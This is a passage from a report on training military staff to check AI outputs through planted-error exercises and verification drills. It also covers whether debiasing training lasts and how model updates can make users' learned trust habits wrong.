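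Exercises should teach people to check flagged outputs instead of rejecting them outright. At ten minutes a check, finding one error takes about 13 minutes in the exercise and 50 minutes in the office, because more of the flags there are false. Fifty minutes is well spent finding an error in a strike plan but hard to justify for one in a newsletter. Instructors could start with many errors so that trainees learn what they look like, then lower the rate and explain why most flags are now false. Some sessions should contain no errors.

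Real weapons are so rare in luggage that airport screeners get little practice at finding them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener whether they spotted it. People are also more likely to miss rare targets. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one in a hundred did.

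A headquarters could copy the method by planting a few errors in routine work throughout the year, which would keep the error rate above its natural level. This is riskier than at an airport, where the false weapon vanishes after the screener responds, because somebody may already have copied a false grid reference into a notebook. The exercise staff would need a register of every planted error and a way to withdraw each one before anybody acts on it. They should keep planted errors out of live targeting.

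Simulated phishing is a less encouraging comparison. Employers send staff fake malicious emails, and anyone who clicks sees a short lesson. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego followed more than 19,500 health-care employees for eight months and found that the failure rate of trained employees was less than two percentage points below that of untrained ones. An earlier ETH Zurich trial in a large company found that such lessons could even make people more likely to click. A plausible reason for the weak results is that people see the lesson just after being caught out, when they want to get back to work. The lesson also reaches only those who fail. In drills with planted AI errors, staff who catch an error or wrongly reject a sound report need feedback too.

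### Subtlety, secrecy and the debrief

Trainees should be able to find a planted error with the evidence they have. An error that places a tank battalion in the middle of a lake is too easy to spot. A wrong casualty estimate is impossible to detect if trainees have no source to compare it against, and practice on it can teach only general doubt. A class can begin with false references, move on to contradictions between two reports, and finish with missing steps. Instructors can check whether the exercise is fair by first trying it on a few experienced officers. If the officers cannot find an error with plenty of time, it should be removed.

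Some instructors prefer errors the AI made itself. *AI Fluency* calls its own errors "organic" and argues that the errors people plant differ from those AI makes, although Morgan's material elsewhere calls some of them planted. Natural errors are more realistic, but nobody knows in advance how many a document contains, so the instructor can't score the exercise properly. A school could collect real errors from everyday use, verify each one, and insert them at a rate it controls.

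Instructors can announce the errors to test whether officers can find them, or leave them unannounced to test whether officers look for them at all. In a short exercise, the instructor can simply announce them. In a longer one, the commander could tell the staff that some AI reports during the month will be false, without saying which, so that nobody feels tricked. The commander could then compare the results with weeks when no errors were planted. The warning may make people more careful, so the results would probably make their ordinary habits look better than they are.

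People probably learn fastest from feedback straight after each decision, but this interrupts a staff exercise and lets them work out how often errors occur. Giving feedback at the end of a shift is a reasonable compromise, provided the instructor works from logs rather than memory. The debrief should cover sound outputs that people rejected as well as errors they missed. The instructor should also ask what evidence was available at the time, since an officer who checked properly and was still deceived has a different problem from one who did not check.

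### A verification drill and its cost

Personnel can practise checking an AI output against independent evidence as a four-step routine. The times below are illustrative and apply to checking one paragraph of an intelligence summary.

Before reading the AI's answer, the officer spends two minutes writing a rough one, such as "two companies, moving south," to have something to compare with the advice. But people often stick to their own wrong answers when the AI is right, so if the two answers differ, the officer should check the evidence, whichever answer looks better.

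The second step is to trace the main claim to its source and read the relevant passage (four minutes). An AI's display can discourage this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. Those who saw a confidence figure for each step of the AI's reasoning did less outside checking than those who saw none, although they did not agree with the AI more often. Those who saw confidence marked on individual words did agree with it more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and an officer who sees the AI's confidence still needs to check the source.

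The officer then spends three minutes working out what would be visible if the AI were wrong and looking for it. If the summary says a bridge is intact, for example, the officer looks for a recent image showing damage. The dissertation's result for adversarial questioning supports this step, with the reservations above. So does the finding that the Berlin students who caught the aid's mistakes spent longer on the readings that did not fit.

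Finally, the officer takes one minute to record which source they opened, what it contained and what they decided. No experiment covered here tested whether keeping this record improves judgement, but it gives the instructor better evidence than memory and makes it harder for the officer to click through a source without reading it.

Checking 40 outputs at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, so staffs have to choose which ones to check closely. *AI Fluency* suggests reviewing legal, personnel and financial documents line by line, spot-checking key facts in reports and briefings, and looking over rough drafts quickly. This can work as long as someone checks a rough draft more closely when it becomes a briefing. Spot-checks should also include a few outputs picked at random, because checking only for known warning signs will miss kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

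For some tasks, the time needed to check the AI's output is a reason not to use it. In the lesson plan's example, calculating a Marine's time in service takes five minutes by hand and about as long to check. A written operation order takes four hours by hand and 45 minutes to review, and the plan gives an AI draft about a 70% chance of being acceptable. If officers had to rewrite the other 30% from scratch, the average order would take about two hours, half the time of writing it by hand. That saving depends on officers catching the bad drafts in review, which is the skill that a planted-error exercise would measure.

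## Whether training lasts, transfers and survives a model update

An officer who learns to catch planted AI errors at a staff college may not need the skill until months later, in a different job and with a newer version of the AI. Psychologists have studied how delays and new tasks affect what people retain from training, though mostly with courses on general errors of judgment. The effects of changing the AI itself have been studied by computer scientists.

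### Two or three months after a computer game

IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournaments, also funded computer games meant to reduce six biases it thought affected all kinds of intelligence analysis. One is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. An officer with this habit who reads an AI's assessment first may then notice only the reports that agree with it.

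In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to play a game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video, both covering the same three biases. In one game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions on limited evidence. After each level they learn how biased their decisions were and answer practice questions with immediate feedback. The video explains the biases and suggests remedies, but viewers get no practice. Participants took bias tests before the training, straight after it and, online, 8 or 12 weeks later.

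| | Fall in bias straight after training | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

Players kept about three-quarters of their overall improvement but less of their improvement on confirmation bias, where the game's effect fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58 in eight weeks.

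Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who watched the video averaged 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising the biases, while those who played the game averaged 59. A school that gave only this test would have chosen the video, even though the players' own answers were less biased.

The participants were paid volunteers from Pittsburgh, not analysts, and about a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. Some of the researchers had helped make the games, although independent analysts confirmed the results. The experiments also had no untrained group, so people may have improved partly because they took similar tests three times. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review from the Dutch research institute TNO, gives some evidence for this. It describes an experiment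 in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than on the day they watched it. The games still reduced bias by more than this.

Korteling and his colleagues at TNO screened 52 articles and kept only those that had tested people at least two weeks after training or had observed their behaviour in a realistic new setting. Of the 12 that qualified, 11 tested games or videos, often on the same few biases, and none followed people for more than 12 weeks. The researchers want studies that last at least a year.

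There is much less evidence of this kind for lessons about AI. Among the lessons described earlier that had a comparison group, the longest reported delay before testing was two days, after the French school workshop. An hour of forecasting training still helped people over a nine-month tournament, which is encouraging, but those forecasters practised throughout it.

### A racing decision at a business school

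The effects of training can last without transferring outside the classroom. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested for transfer among students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students played the missing-neighbour game in a computer laboratory. In one of their ordinary courses, they also had to solve a business case that nobody had announced or linked to the game.

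In the case, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The payoffs favoured racing unless the engine was likely to fail. Two graphs together showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather, but a student who looked at only one of them would probably miss this. The researchers based the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

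Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. According to the abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the inferior choice, but these percentages give a reduction of about 19%, or 13 percentage points.

Students chose their own training sessions, so better decision makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students did score slightly higher on a short reasoning test. However, the gap on the case was wider, 48.0% against 72.7%, among students who played within three days before or after it, and those students should have been more alike.

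It is unclear whether the effect lasted seven weeks or mostly disappeared by then. Of the students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant decline in the effect, but the second group had only 57 students, and its nine-point advantage over untrained students could be due to chance.

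The case also had only one right answer, which was to withdraw, so students who had simply become more cautious would have scored better too. The training did lower students' confidence in their choices. The researchers' analysis of the students' written reasons suggests that trained students argued less one-sidedly for racing. Testing students on a second case in which racing was right would have given stronger evidence.

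This was the only study that met the TNO researchers' standard for transfer to a new setting. They concluded that there is not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions, and suspected that people may learn a trick for a particular kind of problem. Morewedge and colleagues partly answer that concern, because their players also improved on forms of confirmation bias that the game had not taught, but the improvement was measured with test questions rather than real decisions. Transfer can fail even within a single aid, as when the Berlin students' distrust of the alarm did not carry over to the same aid's diagnoses.

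### How an update can make a good habit wrong

Even a perfectly remembered lesson can become wrong if the AI changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes what users learn as a mental model that sorts cases into those where they trust the AI and those where they don't:

m: x → {T, F}

Here x is a case, T means the user trusts the AI to get it right, and F means the user does not. People build this model from experience with one version of the system.

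Suppose an AI gives an officer 100 map coordinates and 100 summaries a week. The officer has learned that usually 20 coordinates but only two summaries are wrong, and so checks every coordinate and no summaries. Then the developer updates the AI. For simplicity, assume that checking an item reveals any error in it.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong coordinates (of 100) | 20 | 2 |
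| Wrong summaries (of 100) | 2 | 8 |
| Right outputs (of 200) | 178 (89%) | 190 (95%) |
| Errors the officer catches | 20 | 2 |
| Errors the officer misses | 2 | 8 |
| Follow rate on wrong outputs | 9% | 80% |

The AI makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before, but four times as many get past the officer, whose habits have not changed. The officer checks only coordinates, and the new mistakes are all in summaries that nobody opens. The officer's experience is also misleading, because the coordinates have become much more accurate and so give the officer a reason to relax.

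*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the earlier version. The paper found that standard machine-learning methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes classification tasks. It proposed retraining the model with an extra penalty for new errors, which are mistakes on cases the old version got right. In the example, at least six of the eight wrong summaries must be new errors. The penalty may reduce accuracy, and an army buying a commercial language model may have little say in whether the developer uses it.

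### Do people notice that the model has changed?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match American Civil War portraits using face-recognition software. Each of eight searches randomly used a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They were right 57% of the time when it had changed and 38% when it had not, so they reported a change slightly more often when there had been none. Yet the old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20, and the screen displayed the number of results for both searches. Participants relied mainly on how accurate the model seemed.

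The portrait usually changed between searches too, which made the models harder to compare, and the participants had never used the software. An officer who has worked with one AI every day for a year might do better. But Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a Civil War photo site for two weeks, letting them switch between an old and a new model, and even these users developed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

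Guidelines for designers recommend telling people about updates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse, and other research in which simply telling people about an update helped to repair trust after failures. Repairing trust is not always an improvement, because an officer who had rightly become wary of the summaries might start trusting them again on reading that a new version had arrived, even if it had not fixed them.

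Commercial models can be replaced within months. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used a version of GPT-4.5 dated February 2025 in three of its experiments. OpenAI had withdrawn that version by the time of the fourth, which used a version of GPT-5 dated August 2025 instead. Armed forces that use commercial models face similar changes, and GenAI.mil went from one company's models to three companies' models within nine months of its launch. This does not show how long a headquarters keeps a given version, and security approval for classified networks may slow replacement.

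Updates also make it harder to learn how often an AI is right from the logs a headquarters could keep. If staff pool six months of recommendations and the model changed after three, the combined accuracy rate doesn't describe either version. The log therefore needs to include the model version for each recommendation.

### Relearning from experience

If nobody tells officers what has changed, they may still learn it by using the AI. The experiments with the consistently wrong assistant show how much this depends on finding out the right answers. American undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued only for right answers, only for wrong ones or for an even mix. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

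| Students who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, told the right answer each time | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students, never told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct students, told each time | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct students, never told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on whether students followed the AI. With feedback, students learned within a few minutes to follow the bad assistant less. They usually began with high trust and lost it as they noticed mistakes. An officer who starts using a new version may likewise trust it until something visibly goes wrong.

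The third row of the table is the closest to what happens after a bad update. These students had confidently given a correct answer, and the AI then argued for a wrong one. When feedback had confirmed four earlier right answers from the AI, 67% of students abandoned their correct answer. Students without feedback had less reason to trust the same AI, and 38% abandoned theirs. Feedback taught students to trust the AI's good record, which was then a poor guide to its next answer. An AI that was excellent before a bad update would benefit from the same trust after it.

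The comparison is limited because the model did not change during the conversations, four answers are a very short record, and the researchers had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible. The conversations ended after the fifth answer, so it is unknown how quickly students who had misplaced their trust would have recovered. People in the dot-counting experiment adjusted within 50 trials, but they too had immediate feedback.

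### Refreshers, retraining and error profiles

A refresher course is the obvious remedy for forgetting. Four studies in the TNO review compared playing a game once with playing it twice. In three of them, playing twice worked better, at least for some biases, though in one of the three the benefit appeared only after 12 weeks. These studies don't show how often officers need a refresher. A staff college could find out by randomly assigning its graduates to be tested three months, six months or a year after the course. Each graduate should take only one delayed test, because taking a test is itself practice.

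A refresher that repeats the original lesson does not help personnel adjust to a model update. It would make the officer in the example even more determined to check coordinates.

Retraining people at each update would solve this, but a 45-minute lesson for the 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil would take nearly 1.3 million working hours each time. Retraining is more realistic for a few hundred people who work with one targeting system. Some updates will make little difference to their work, so it makes sense to retrain them only when the system's pattern of errors changes.

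Somebody has to measure a system's error profile to know that the pattern has changed. The profile lists how often the system is wrong on each kind of task, such as 2% for coordinates and 8% for summaries. The developer's overall accuracy score cannot replace it, because in the example that score would rise from 89% to 95%, which would look like an improvement. Mohanty and colleagues note that thorough testing is often impractical once people use a model for work its developers did not foresee, but a much smaller test would be enough for a headquarters. It could keep 100 source documents for which experts have agreed what a correct summary must contain, have each new version summarise them, and raise the alarm if five or more summaries were wrong. With the error rates in the example, this would catch the bad update about nine times in ten and give a false alarm for an unchanged system about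 once in twenty.

A published profile is useful only if people act on it. The onboarding lessons for driving images improved people's decisions, but a one-page notice might not.

The remaining option is to teach checking habits that don't depend on a particular model version, but these waste effort when errors are concentrated in one place. Suppose the officer has time for 100 checks a week and can divide them in different ways.

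| Weekly checks | Errors missed before the update | Errors missed after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coordinates | 2 | 8 |
| 50 coordinates, 50 summaries | 11 | 5 |
| 80 coordinates, 20 summaries | About 6 | About 7 |
| 100 summaries | 20 | 2 |

An even split would have been much worse than the old habit before the update and only moderately better after it. The 80–20 split catches few extra errors itself, but checking 20 randomly chosen summaries a week lets the officer estimate how often summaries are wrong, which checking coordinates cannot do. After five weeks the officer would have checked 100 summaries and found about eight mistakes instead of about two, enough to justify moving most of the checks to summaries. Before the update, however, the 80–20 split misses about four more errors a week than the old habit. That would be far too many for strike coordinates, so the officer would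 need additional time to check summaries without checking fewer coordinates.

These figures support testing each version before staff receive it, since a headquarters can do in a day what would take one officer five weeks. Random checks are still a useful backup, because the test documents may not resemble the reports that staff later receive, and a supplier may change a model without announcing it.

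Instructors can also simulate a model update. Halfway through an exercise, they could move the planted errors from the coordinates to the summaries. They could then tell a randomly chosen half of the trainees that the AI has a new version. The logs would show how long each group kept checking the coordinates instead of the summaries, and whether the announcement helped.
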